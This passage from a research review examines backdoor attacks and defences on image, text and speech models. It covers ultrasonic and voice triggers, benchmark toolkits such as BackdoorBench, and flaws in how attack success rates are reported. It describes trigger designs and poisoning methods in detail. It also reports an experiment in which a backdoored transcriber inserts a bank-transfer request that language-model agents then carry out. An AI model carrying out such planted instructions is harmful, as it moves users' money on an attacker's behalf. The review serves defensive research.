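Koffas and colleagues used a tone of 21 kHz, which needs a sampling rate above 42 kHz. They up-sampled the clips from 16 to 44.1 kHz, using software to calculate extra points between the existing ones, and then added the tone. Up-sampling doesn't add high frequencies, so the clean clips were almost silent between 8 and 22 kHz, and the trigger had little other sound to compete with in this range. The BadNets trigger stood out in a similar way against the dark corner of the MNIST images. A microphone recording at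 44.1 kHz would pick up hissing consonants and background noise above 8 kHz, so the trigger would probably stand out less.

What happens without up-sampling depends on the software. If it filters the tone before reducing the sampling rate, the trigger disappears. If it simply calculates a 21 kHz tone at 16,000 points per second, point number $n$ is

$$\sin\left(2\pi \cdot \frac{21{,}000}{16{,}000}\, n\right) = \sin\left(2\pi \cdot \frac{5{,}000}{16{,}000}\, n\right),$$

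because the two angles differ by $2\pi n$, a whole number of turns. The result is a 5 kHz tone, which anyone with normal hearing would notice.

Several papers nevertheless report results for "ultrasonic" triggers on 16 kHz data.

| Paper | Tone | Stated sampling rate | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koffas and colleagues | 21 kHz | 44.1 kHz after up-sampling | Over 99 in the best settings |
| Xin and colleagues | 21 kHz | 44.1 kHz in one place, 16 kHz in another | 14.58 (CNN), 2.45 (LSTM) |
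| Cai and colleagues | Not stated | 16 kHz | 97.13 to 99.33 on ten words |
| Yao and colleagues | Not stated | 16 kHz | 92.61 to 96.41 |
| Xin and lv | 6 kHz | Not stated | 99.58 to 99.65 |
| Wang and colleagues | Not stated | 16 kHz | 100 |

The low numbers from Xin and colleagues are what the theory predicts for 16 kHz, and they give the same explanation. The same trigger had an attack success rate of 99.79% on their other dataset, a collection of eating sounds. Their description of the set-up gives 44.1 kHz for Speech Commands and 16 kHz for the eating sounds, but they probably swapped the two sampling rates.

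Cai et al., Yao et al. and Wang et al. don't mention up-sampling. Cai et al. probably did it anyway, since Koffas is a co-author and ten listeners judged all the ultrasonic clips they heard to be natural. For the other two papers, it is hard to tell whether the trigger was really inaudible. Xin and Lv's 6 kHz tone is well within human hearing, although they call it inaudible.

A trigger above 20 kHz also threatens only systems that record at a high sampling rate. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that 16 kHz is the preferred sampling rate for speech recognition and that a filter could remove the trigger.

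### Recognising speakers and emotions

Other papers attack models that identify who is speaking. In speaker identification, the model picks one person from a fixed list, so the attacker can choose a target label as usual. In speaker verification, the model decides whether a voice matches one a user enrolled earlier, and the attacker wants it to accept a stranger's voice.

Wang and colleagues tested both identification and verification. For identification, they used 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, and attacked an x-vector network, which turns a recording of any length into a list of numbers that describes the voice. They say they trained on one part of LibriSpeech and evaluated on its standard test set, but this description must be incomplete, because the speakers in that test set don't appear in the training data. They probably held back some recordings of the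 251 training speakers. For verification, they used a model trained on TIMIT, an older collection of read sentences.

The detector STEP changes each clip in two ways and needs only the model's predicted label. It mixes the clip with other speech, which should change the prediction unless a strong trigger controls it. It also adds noise or echo, or changes the speed slightly, which should not change the prediction for a clean clip but may disable a delicate trigger. Over seven attacks, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98 for speaker identification and 0.93 for a convolutional network on Speech Commands.

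VoxCeleb2 consists of recordings of celebrities. It is useful for experiments that need many recordings of one person, but it has no transcripts, so researchers who use it for transcription have to generate them.

For emotion recognition, Yao and colleagues used the Emotional Speech Dataset and IEMOCAP, a set of recorded dialogues. Xin and Lv also tested AudioMNIST, a set of spoken digits. Their clean models classified over 99.5% of the clips correctly, so AudioMNIST is about as easy to classify as the MNIST images.

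### Playing the trigger through the air

Most experiments add the trigger to the sound file. A real attacker may have to play it through a loudspeaker, in a room with echoes and other sounds, to a microphone that loses some frequencies.

Koffas and colleagues tested their attack with an Android app on a phone, using their strongest setting, a one-second trigger. The attack worked only in silence, because speech drowned out the tone. With home cinema speakers, the attack success rate was above 80% at distances up to one metre. With a laptop, the rate was high only when the phone was right beside the laptop.

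Audible triggers are also less effective when played over the air. Cai and colleagues played their clips through computer speakers to a smartphone half a metre away. The pitch trigger's average attack success rate was 53%, compared with 93% for digital clips of ten words. The voice trigger's rate fell less, from 97% to 80%. They suspect the phone didn't capture the pitch trigger's high tone well.

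The attacks in *STEP* did better. Wang and colleagues played triggered clips in a meeting room and recorded them with three phones, making 180 recordings. On speaker identification, all three attacks worked every time. On Speech Commands, a natural sound worked every time, a sine tone worked in 90% of recordings, and a simulated room echo worked in 93.3%. STEP detected every successful attack. Each percentage is based on only 30 recordings, and the poisoning rate was 20%, compared with 1% in the tests by Cai and colleagues.

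### From single words to full transcription

A transcription model writes a sequence of words instead of choosing one label. Researchers measure its accuracy by the word error rate (WER),

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript.

Earlier attacks on transcription usually paired a sound with one fixed sentence. A defender can find the poisoned clips by looking for identical transcripts, or sometimes remove the trigger by cutting the parts without speech. Neither weakness is visible in word classification, where thousands of clips share a label.

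In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) avoid both weaknesses by changing one word at a time. Software finds when each word in a recording starts and ends. The attacker puts about 400 milliseconds of faint noise over one word and replaces only that word in the transcript, for instance "denied" with "allowed". They tested the attack in English and Lithuanian on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. They attacked two sizes of OpenAI's Whisper and two other transcription models, MMS and SpeechT5. The average attack success rate was 89.3%.

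Four defences, including anti-backdoor learning and adversarial neuron pruning, reduced the average to 29.1%. But they also raised the clean WER from 21.5% to 45.0%, which would make the transcripts almost useless. Experiments with only ten words can't detect this loss of accuracy, which Nafez and colleagues argue is hard to avoid with large vocabularies because suppressing one word redistributes probability among many competing ones.

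In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) use a particular person's voice as the trigger, so their attack needs no added sound. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench, whose recordings they took from VoxCeleb2. They first trained each model to tell speakers apart, then to write "I am hacked" whenever Dench spoke. They used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning model, and tested on recording sessions kept out of training.

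| Victim model | Type | ASR (%) | False alarms on FLEURS (%) | WER on FLEURS, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Transcription | 90.2 | 0.0 | 6.69 → 13.24 |
| Parakeet | Transcription | 97.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 → 10.29 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Audio-language | 77.4 | 26.12 | 5.87 → 30.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Audio-language | 92.4 | 19.46 | 9.90 → 26.32 |

Krčo and colleagues tested their attack on FLEURS, a speech dataset they hadn't used for training. The audio-language models, which feed sound directly into a large language model, wrote the attacker's sentence for about a fifth to a quarter of the clips, even though Dench, whose voice is the trigger, wasn't speaking. Such false alarms stayed below 0.4% on LibriSpeech, which they had used for training, so testing only on LibriSpeech would have made the attack seem much more precise than it is. The results also varied a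 lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points for the attack success rate on Whisper-medium.

In another test, Krčo and colleagues made the speech model add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcript. The request appeared in 96.9% of the transcripts. They then passed these to GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and three versions of Claude, all with access to a simulated bank. The language models made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Fine-tuning the speech model on clean data removed the backdoor.

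There is a little more research on audio-language models. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) claims to be the first study of acoustic backdoors in these models, and reports that poisoning a small share of examples is enough to plant one. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) cites work by Fortier and colleagues that uses background noises or particular frequency patterns as triggers.

### Long recordings, accents and languages

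A 100-millisecond trigger fills a tenth of a Speech Commands clip but only 0.3% of the 30 seconds that Whisper processes at a time. Koffas and colleagues found that longer triggers had a higher attack success rate, so the share of the recording that the trigger fills could matter. Its position could matter too, because on their small convolutional network a short trigger worked worst in the middle of the clip, where it overlapped with the word. Continuous speech has fewer quiet gaps, and an attacker can't always predict where they will be.

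Speech Commands has many speakers, but the six papers pool them all in their main results, so a trigger that worked badly with some accents would still have a high average. Speech Commands also has only English words. Half of the speakers in the Emotional Speech Dataset speak Chinese, but Yao and colleagues trained only on the English half.

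## What have shared toolkits standardised?

The six speech papers discussed above used one dataset in six different ways, and papers on text vary similarly in how they use SST-2. To prevent this, researchers build toolkits, which are shared code for running many attacks and defences under common settings. Differences between results then reflect the methods rather than how each group trained its models. The main toolkit for images is BackdoorBench, whose results are cited in earlier sections.

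### What a toolkit fixes and what it leaves open

Someone who wants to try BadNets on CIFAR-10 goes through three steps, which Wu and colleagues describe in the instructions for their code:

1. One script draws the trigger. In their example, it is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner.
2. A second script trains the network on the poisoned images and saves the backdoored model and the data in a folder.
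3. A third script loads that folder and runs a defence, such as anti-backdoor learning.

The toolkit handles the rest. It loads and resizes the images, chooses which ones to poison, and supplies the networks, the training recipe and the code for each attack and defence. It also computes the metrics. Besides the defence effectiveness rating, Wu and colleagues introduced a second score in 2024, the robust improvement rate:

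$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0, G) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $G$ is the gain in robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label, and $\Delta_{\text{ACC}}$ is the drop in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%.

Most of these settings are defaults that users can override in a configuration file or on the command line. If a paper reports only that it "used BackdoorBench", readers don't know the poisoning rate, the number of training passes or the strength of the defence.

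Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights, and a threshold set by the user determines how many. Wu and colleagues fixed it at 0.2 in 2022, the value the method's inventors had suggested. When they later varied the settings of this and two other pruning defences on CIFAR-10, both clean accuracy and attack success rate changed greatly. A comparison under common settings therefore measures each method at its default, which may suit one dataset much better than another.

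A shared training recipe has the same drawback. In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained every network from scratch using the most basic method. On clean CIFAR-10 data, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% accuracy, but EfficientNet-B3, which normally classifies images very well, reached only 64.69%.

### How BackdoorBench grew

| Version | Attacks in the toolkit | Defences in the toolkit | Evaluations reported | Networks tested |
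|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, 2022 | 8 | 9 | 8,000 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large, DenseNet-161 |
| Preprint, January 2024 | 16 | 27 | 11,492 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 |
| Preprint, July 2024 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 | The same four |
| Journal paper, August 2025 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 | Four networks |

(ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows some design choices from transformers.)

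The total for 2022 is a simple product. Wu and colleagues combined eight attacks with nine defences, counted "no defence" as a tenth option, and repeated this for five poisoning rates, five networks and four datasets:

$$8 \times (9 + 1) \times 5 \times 5 \times 4 = 8{,}000.$$

So 800 of the 8,000 evaluations involve no defence. The true total may also be lower, and the paper's introduction says "up to 8,000". Two of the attacks are clean-label, so with a single target class they can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet. But the grid includes rates of 5% and 10% for both datasets, and 1% for Tiny ImageNet, which makes 500 combinations that nobody can run as described.

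The two 2024 preprints are versions of one paper, with the same title and ten authors. The January version already includes the newer networks and tests 12 attacks against 16 defences. By July, Wu and colleagues had added four attacks and five defences to the toolkit but still reported results for the same 12 attacks and 16 defences. The journal version, published in August 2025, reports the same number of evaluations and increases the number of analysis tools from 18 to 23.

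Twelve attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets give 15,360 combinations, even without the "no defence" option. The figure of 11,492 is about a quarter lower, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why in the main text. The limit on clean-label attacks would account for 640 of the 3,868 missing combinations if both clean-label attacks are in the grid. Other runs may have failed, or some defences may not work on every network.

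The released code also contains less than the journal paper describes. Its public list has 16 attacks, 28 defences, the same four datasets, and all eight networks from the 2022 and 2024 papers. It has fewer defences than the paper mainly because FREAK, AEVA and SCALE-UP are missing, but also because the paper lists two uses of STRIP as separate defences.

The four missing attacks are Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman. The first three are particularly relevant to defenders because they were designed to evade existing defences. Someone who tests a defence against every attack on the public list would miss them and could easily overestimate the defence.

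### Findings from the large grid

The best-known finding is that a higher poisoning rate can make a backdoor easier to remove, as described at the start. In another example, adversarial neuron pruning removed 328 neurons against the clean-label attack SIG at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that more poisoning helps the defender by making the differences between clean and poisoned images clearer.

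Wu and colleagues also found that, after a defence, most of the triggered CIFAR-10 images that no longer received the attacker's label got their true label back. This happened less often on GTSRB, less still on CIFAR-100, and least often on Tiny ImageNet. The four datasets have 10, 43, 100 and 200 classes respectively, and Wu and colleagues think that having more classes makes it harder to recover the true label.

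Recovery may also be worse on Tiny ImageNet because an unattacked PreAct-ResNet18 classifies only 57.81% of the test images correctly, so a defence can hardly restore the right label to all the triggered ones. But this can't explain the result for GTSRB, where the same network is right 98.11% of the time and recovery is still worse than on CIFAR-10. The number of classes probably matters, although its effect looks larger in the grid than it is.

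The 2022 results on architecture are less convincing. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, BadNets, WaNet and two other attacks failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, while PreAct-ResNet18 was easy to attack. But EfficientNet-B3, which is not in the 2024 grid, had barely learned to classify the clean images, so it may have failed to learn the trigger too. Wu and colleagues took the result as a reason to look for more robust architectures.

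Anti-backdoor learning, a defence, assumes that networks fit poisoned images faster than clean ones. In the 2024 experiments with PreAct-ResNet18 this was usually true, but with BadNets the network sometimes learned the poisoned images more slowly, even though the finished backdoor worked well. Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, interferes with BadNets' small trigger patch. If so, their training included augmentation, which the 2022 paper gives as an example of something they had left out.

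### Toolkits for images, text and speech

*TrojanZoo* (2022) came out shortly before BackdoorBench and covers only image classification. In it, Pang, Zhang and colleagues describe eight attacks, 14 defences and 16 metrics. They found that a one-pixel trigger is often enough, which fits what Gu and colleagues saw on MNIST. They also found that an attacker often does better by training a backdoored model from scratch than by modifying a clean one.

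Li and colleagues, who wrote the survey *Backdoor Learning*, maintain BackdoorBox, a Python toolbox for attacks and defences on images. Researchers can call its methods individually, so it suits those who want to add an existing attack to their own experiment. OpenBackdoor, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), does a similar job for text. Its developers last changed the code in April 2023, according to the *OpenBackdoor* listing on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software.

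*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) covers all three kinds of data, with 11 datasets, 17 attacks, seven defences and 22 models. Its audio datasets include GTZAN, a collection of music sorted by genre, and VoxCeleb1, a set of recordings of 1,251 speakers. Yu and colleagues chose the 11 datasets partly because backdoor researchers use them widely, but they cite no backdoor paper that uses GTZAN or VoxCeleb1.

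BackdoorMBTI lets researchers test on less common datasets, but its published experiments use only three of its 11 datasets, and these are the most common ones: CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, SST-2 with BERT, and Speech Commands with a small convolutional network. The poisoning rate is 10% throughout.

The toolkit does show how hard it is to move a defence from one kind of data to another. Its version of fine-pruning works on batch normalisation layers, which BERT doesn't have. After fine-pruning, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was always either 49.08% or 50.92%, and the ASR was either 0% or 100%. These results occur when a model gives every sentence the same label, so the ASR of 0% in two of the runs doesn't mean the defence worked. Neural Cleanse has no results for text or speech.

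Fine-tuning worked on all three kinds of data. It reduced the attack success rate of a fixed-sentence trigger on BERT from 100% to 26.40%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 88.07% to 79.70%.

The image results also call for some caution. With BadNets, the ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of only 77.10% on CIFAR-10 before any defence, compared with 91.32% for the PreAct-ResNet18 in the worked example at the start. Neural Cleanse, which Yu and colleagues say "excels in image defense", reduced the ASR from 94.86% to 0.06% but also reduced clean accuracy to 48.91%. The defence effectiveness rating would still be 83%, but the robust improvement rate would be 43%, lower than the score for using no defence. In the worked example, Neural Cleanse lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

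BackdoorMBTI can also add random noise to the data and mislabel a quarter of the examples, to imitate messy real data. Yu and colleagues report that wrong labels helped the detectors, raising their average accuracy from 62.8% to 68.2%. The rise is probably an artefact of the metric. If 10% of the examples are poisoned, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate, so a detector can raise its accuracy by flagging fewer examples.

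Activation clustering splits the examples in each class into two groups according to the network's internal activations and treats the smaller group as poisoned. Against SSBA, an attack that uses a different trigger for each image, its accuracy rose from 53.75% to 66.39% when labels were wrong, but the share of poisoned images it found fell from 45.78% to 29.60%. Even without wrong labels, the reported scores imply that only about one in ten flagged images was poisoned, no better than flagging images at random.

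| Toolkit | Kind of data | Datasets | Architectures | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | Images | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | Eight, including PreAct-ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 | Journal paper, August 2025 |
| TrojanZoo | Images | Six | Five main networks | August 2024 |
| BackdoorBox | Images | Not listed | Not listed | About March 2025 |
| OpenBackdoor | Text | Include SST-2, IMDB, AG News | Pretrained language models | April 2023 |
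| BackdoorMBTI | Images, text, audio | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, GTSRB, CelebA; SST-2, IMDB, DBpedia, AG News; Speech Commands, GTZAN, VoxCeleb1 | 22, including ResNet-18, BERT and a small convolutional network | About November 2024 |
| BackdoorLLM | Generated text | Include Alpaca, AdvBench, SST-2, AG News | GPT-2, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral | May 2025 or later |
| BackFed | Federated learning | Not listed | Not listed | 2025 |

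The date for TrojanZoo comes from Ecosyste.ms' *trojanzoo* listing, and the date for BackdoorMBTI comes from Ecosyste.ms' *backdoor-detection* page. Most of the dates are based on records from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, so developers may have changed some of the code since.

The last two toolkits in the table serve newer areas. BackdoorLLM is the benchmark for generative models described earlier. Li, Huang and colleagues added a set of defences to it in May 2025. BackFed, listed on Ecosyste.ms, is for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

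Yu and colleagues say that BackdoorBench supports text as well as images, but with separate code for each. The 2022 BackdoorBench paper has a supplement on language, but all four datasets in the public list are image datasets, and in 2024 Wu and colleagues still named language and speech as future plans.

### Do new papers use the toolkits?

Researchers seem to borrow code and conventions from toolkits more often than they cite the toolkits' published results. Xu and colleagues, for example, needed BackdoorBench's working code to test never-poisoned models, and existing results would have been little help.

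Researchers have practical reasons not to rely on BackdoorBench's leaderboard, its public table of results. It doesn't include new attacks, or old attacks tested with a new network or a different amount of clean data. Even when the right combination is there, researchers may prefer to rerun it alongside their own method, so that both use the same code version and victim model.

Toolkits have had less influence on text and speech. OpenBackdoor has been available since 2022, but the two most recent text classification papers discussed above still use different versions of SST-2 and different target labels. The 2026 speech paper *STEP* uses a poisoning rate of 20%, twice BackdoorMBTI's default.

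GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects, show the same pattern, although they are a crude measure and the counts come from different dates. BackdoorBox had 548 stars, TrojanZoo 276, OpenBackdoor 179 and BackdoorMBTI only 20. The maintainers of BackdoorBox also keep a reading list of backdoor papers, which had 1,107 stars, about twice as many as the toolbox.

### The case for a common grid, and the objection

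Wu and colleagues publish a common set of backdoored models, together with their poisoned training and test data. Researchers can test a new defence on these models without first training hundreds of their own. Because everyone starts from the same models, nobody can choose ones that happen to suit their own method.

It can also reveal patterns that a typical paper would miss. Wu and colleagues found the strange effect of the poisoning rate only because they tried five rates with every defence. Many papers test only one rate, so they cannot detect this effect.

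However, a mistake in shared code affects everyone who uses it, as with the WaNet learning rate described earlier. Wu and colleagues also leave out methods with many steps or settings because their results are hard to reproduce, so the grid is biased towards simpler ones. Baoyuan Wu, who directs the project, co-wrote the papers behind seven of the 28 defences in the public list. This isn't unusual for a benchmark, and anyone can inspect the code, but a group may well tune its own methods more carefully than those of its competitors.

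A more serious objection is that a fixed grid keeps researchers focused on small images. Between 2022 and 2025, BackdoorBench grew from eight attacks to 20 and from nine defences to 32, and Wu and colleagues replaced most of the networks. They kept the same four datasets, and their papers list no image size above 64 by 64 pixels for any of them. Researchers who use the defaults will test on these datasets, and reviewers can hardly object to a paper that follows the standard benchmark.

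CIFAR-10 was already common in backdoor research before any shared toolkit existed. BackdoorBench adopted datasets that were already in use, and it provides instructions for adding others. But adding a dataset, preparing triggers for it and rerunning all the older defences takes much more work than using the datasets already included.

Most defences in the grid were rated clearly less effective on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. Adversarial neuron pruning was one of them, although it had worked very well on the other three. Wu and colleagues concluded that researchers need to test defences on larger datasets, by which they meant ones like Tiny ImageNet. The supplement to their 2022 paper also included tests with a vision transformer and with ImageNet. A vision transformer became part of the main grid in 2024, but ImageNet did not.

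## Why can the numbers in two papers often not be compared?

Two papers can both report an attack success rate (ASR) for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 but base it on quite different experiments. The experiments may differ in the poisoning rate, the training recipe, the amount of clean data the defender gets, the number of runs, or which images count towards the ASR. A toolkit standardizes some of these choices, but its defaults can also distort results.

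### An early demonstration

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020; ICML 2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced four attacks on image classifiers, each in a setting close to its original paper, and then changed one component at a time. Two plant backdoors. The other two, feature collision and convex polytope, have no trigger and are meant to get one chosen image misclassified.

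In the original settings, the success rates ranged from 69% to 92%. Most of the changes lowered them, sometimes by a lot:

- The hidden-trigger backdoor attack, whose poisoned training images don't show the trigger, succeeded 69% of the time on a modified AlexNet but as little as 18% on ResNet-18.
- When the victim's training included random flips and crops, which are standard practice, all four attacks became much weaker. Convex polytope fell from 88% to 19%.
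- Larger triggers worked better. The hidden-trigger paper had used a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and the clean-label backdoor paper one of 3 by 3, so comparing their published results also compares a large trigger with a small one.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested the attacks under common rules, with the same limit on how much an attacker may alter each pixel. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the clean-label backdoor attack succeeded 1% of the time and the hidden-trigger attack 2.67%. A network without any backdoor makes the same mistake almost as often as one subjected to the clean-label attack.

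The ranking of the attacks also depended on the setting. In one test on CIFAR-10, convex polytope beat feature collision 33% to 22%, but on Tiny ImageNet it lost 14% to 49%. Neither is a backdoor attack, and the gaps between the two backdoor attacks in the common tests are too small to rank them reliably.

### Poisoning rates and missing measurements

In the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, the most common poisoning rates are 1% and 5%. About one in ten papers tests a rate of 20%, and about one in twenty tests 0.5%. The worked example at the start uses 10%, so many papers have no result that is directly comparable, even to this ordinary one.

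Even at the same poisoning rate, results may not be comparable if the datasets differ in size, as the two versions of SST-2 do. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and varied the number of training images. They found no consistent trend, and the curves for the feature collision and convex polytope attacks crossed, so a different dataset size could change which attack did better.

Many papers also leave out the ASR before any defence, so readers can't tell whether there was a working backdoor to remove. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, the clean-label attack Narcissus never exceeded an average ASR of 0.17% on MNIST, even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would appear to stop it completely.

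About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report ASR, but only about 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. Some omissions are reasonable, since a method that only detects poisoned data may report its detection accuracy instead. But a defence that modifies the model can ruin its accuracy on clean data, and then the ASR means very little.

Abad and colleagues report that, on ImageNet-1K, models that had never been attacked had an average ASR of 50% after neural attention distillation. The models' clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a model scores if it gives every image the same label. The ASR of such a model is either 0% or 100%, as with BERT after fine-pruning in BackdoorMBTI, so the 50% average is not evidence of a backdoor.

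Most papers don't discuss what their defence does to a model without a backdoor, though slightly more now do. The damage can be large. Abad and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-100 without an attack. The networks' average accuracy fell from about 80% to 39.6% after I-BAU, a defence that trains the model to ignore small changes that could act as triggers. Each defence was run with its default settings, so careful tuning might have avoided some of this loss.

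Only about 5% of the papers report how long the defence takes to run. Two defences with the same ASR and clean accuracy can therefore look equally good even if one takes minutes and the other takes a day.

### Clean data and tuning

As described earlier, fine-pruning reduces accuracy much less when the defender has more clean data. Xu and colleagues looked up how much data the papers introducing five well-known defences allowed the defender. The most recent of these papers, *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), introduced FT-SAM, a variant of fine-tuning.

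| Defence | Clean data for the defender | Reported loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning (2018) | Amount not stated | 0.2 |
| Neural Cleanse (2019) | 10% | Up to 3.6 |
| Neural attention distillation (2021) | 5% | 2.66 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (2021) | 1% | 1.47 |
| FT-SAM (2023) | 5% | Gain of 0.86 |

The last column does not give a fair ranking of the defences, because the papers use different attacks, victim models and amounts of clean data. None of the five papers measured how much its defence degrades a model that was never poisoned.

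Results also depend on how researchers choose a defence's settings. In the main tests by Xu and colleagues, the software chose the threshold for adversarial neuron pruning using the ASR on the test set, which a real defender can't measure without knowing the trigger. The defence then lowered a never-poisoned model's accuracy by 2.49 points, compared with 6.44 points under a rule that doesn't use the ASR.

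*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also reports its detector at the threshold that gives the best score. The paper is stricter when a detector refuses to classify a suspicious image, and counts the refusal as an error if the image is clean. If refused images were left out of the calculation, a detector could raise its clean accuracy by refusing the difficult ones.

### One run or several

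ASR varied so much across ten repeated runs that Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well as the average. If two papers report only averages, a ten-point difference in ASR between them may be due to chance.

The attack can also fail in some runs. Xu and colleagues trained eleven models with BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet, changing only the random seed. Eight had an ASR between 93.8% and 98.8%, but the other three reached only 36.9%, 64.1% and 75.1%. These three had normal clean accuracy, so a researcher could have noticed the failure only from the ASR. A group that trains a single WaNet model this way has roughly a one in four chance of testing its defence on a weak backdoor.

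Attacks that take a lot of computing are especially likely to have few trials behind them. The hidden-trigger paper reported only ten on CIFAR-10, according to Schwarzschild and colleagues. If the true success rate is $p$ and there are $n$ independent trials, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a success rate of 69%, this is about 15 points with ten trials and 4.6 points with 100.

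### Which images count towards the ASR

The formula for ASR given at the start leaves out test images that already belong to the target class, as does the definition in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). Some other papers don't mention this exclusion. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) defines ASR as the probability that the model predicts the target class once the trigger is in the image, and *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares the model's predictions on the test dataset with the target label. The code behind such papers may still leave these images out, but readers can't tell from the definition.

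To see how much this matters, take a model with no backdoor and a test set with $K$ classes of equal size. Suppose the trigger has no effect on the model, its accuracy is $a$, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Each image from another class then has a probability of $(1-a)/(K-1)$ of receiving the target label by mistake, so

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{target class excluded}} = \frac{1-a}{K-1}.$$

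If the target class counts too, its correctly classified images are added to these mistakes:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all images}} = \frac{1}{K}\,a + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-a}{K-1} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

If the trigger has no effect, a ten-class model with 95% accuracy has an ASR of about 0.6% when test images from the target class are excluded and 10% when they are included. In the second case, 9.5 of the 10 percentage points come from images that the model classified correctly. For a balanced two-class task such as sentiment analysis, with 92% accuracy, the figures are 8% and 50%.

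Whether the triggered aeroplanes are counted matters much less while a backdoor is working. In the worked example, the ASR was 95.03% before any defence, and counting them would raise it only to about 95.5%. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 1.48%, and counting them would raise it to about 11%. If two papers counted differently, a reader could easily conclude that one defence had removed the backdoor and the other had left part of it in place, even though both had produced the same model.

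The published ASR sometimes shows whether the target class was counted. An ASR far below 10% on CIFAR-10 almost certainly excludes it, because otherwise the model would have to misclassify most triggered aeroplanes. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues state that ASR and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100%. This is always true only if the target class is left out, because an aeroplane labelled "aeroplane" would count towards both. With that class included, the clean ten-class model above would have an ASR of 10% and a robust accuracy of 95%, a total of 105%.

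Some attacks work only on images from one source class, so *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) computes their ASR on the 1,000 test images of that class. A clean model labelled 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as removed once the ASR is 5% or lower. That threshold is reasonable in their own tests, but a defence that only restored this clean model's behaviour would leave the ASR of a dog-to-cat attack at 6.1%, so the backdoor would not count as removed.

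In text, rewriting a sentence to insert a trigger may change its meaning enough to cause a mistake. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) examined syntactic and style triggers and found that the trigger wasn't responsible for most of the misclassifications. The paper proposes subtracting the ASR of a clean model $f_c$ from that of the poisoned model $f_p$, both measured on the same triggered texts $T$:

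$$\text{ASRD} = \left|\text{ASR}(f_p, T) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T)\right|.$$

By this measure, the syntactic trigger was much stronger than the style trigger. Subtracting also removes most of the difference between the two ways of counting when the backdoor is weak. Using the absolute value is slightly odd, however, because a poisoned model that gives the target label less often than a clean one would still get a positive score.

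### A learning rate that never falls

The training recipe can change a result even when two groups use the same toolkit, attack and architecture. The WaNet learning rate mentioned at the start is one such case, which Xu and colleagues traced through BackdoorBench in *TARE*, a preprint from October 2026. ("Tare" is the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts to find the weight of the goods.)

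The learning rate determines how far each training step changes the weights. Training normally starts with large steps and finishes with small ones, which let the network settle. BackdoorBench trains most victim models for 100 passes through the data and lowers the rate gradually. For three of its sixteen attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the configuration files instead schedule sudden drops. The rate never falls for these attacks because the first drop is scheduled after pass 100, when training is already over.

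The steps suited the attackers' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench shortened the training but kept the old schedule. As a result, the three attacks' victim models are the three least accurate in 30 of the 31 CIFAR comparisons that Xu and colleagues checked on the public leaderboard at poisoning rates up to 5%.

On PreAct-ResNet18, fine-tuning tends to bring a poorly trained model to about the same accuracy whatever its starting accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the under-trained or otherwise damaged victim models had accuracies between 90.0% and 93.5% after fine-tuning, so victims that start below this range gain accuracy.

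To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. They trained eleven models for each of the four combinations of attack and schedule, and paired each backdoored model with an otherwise identical control that was never poisoned. The table shows the controls' accuracy, with the last column averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation.

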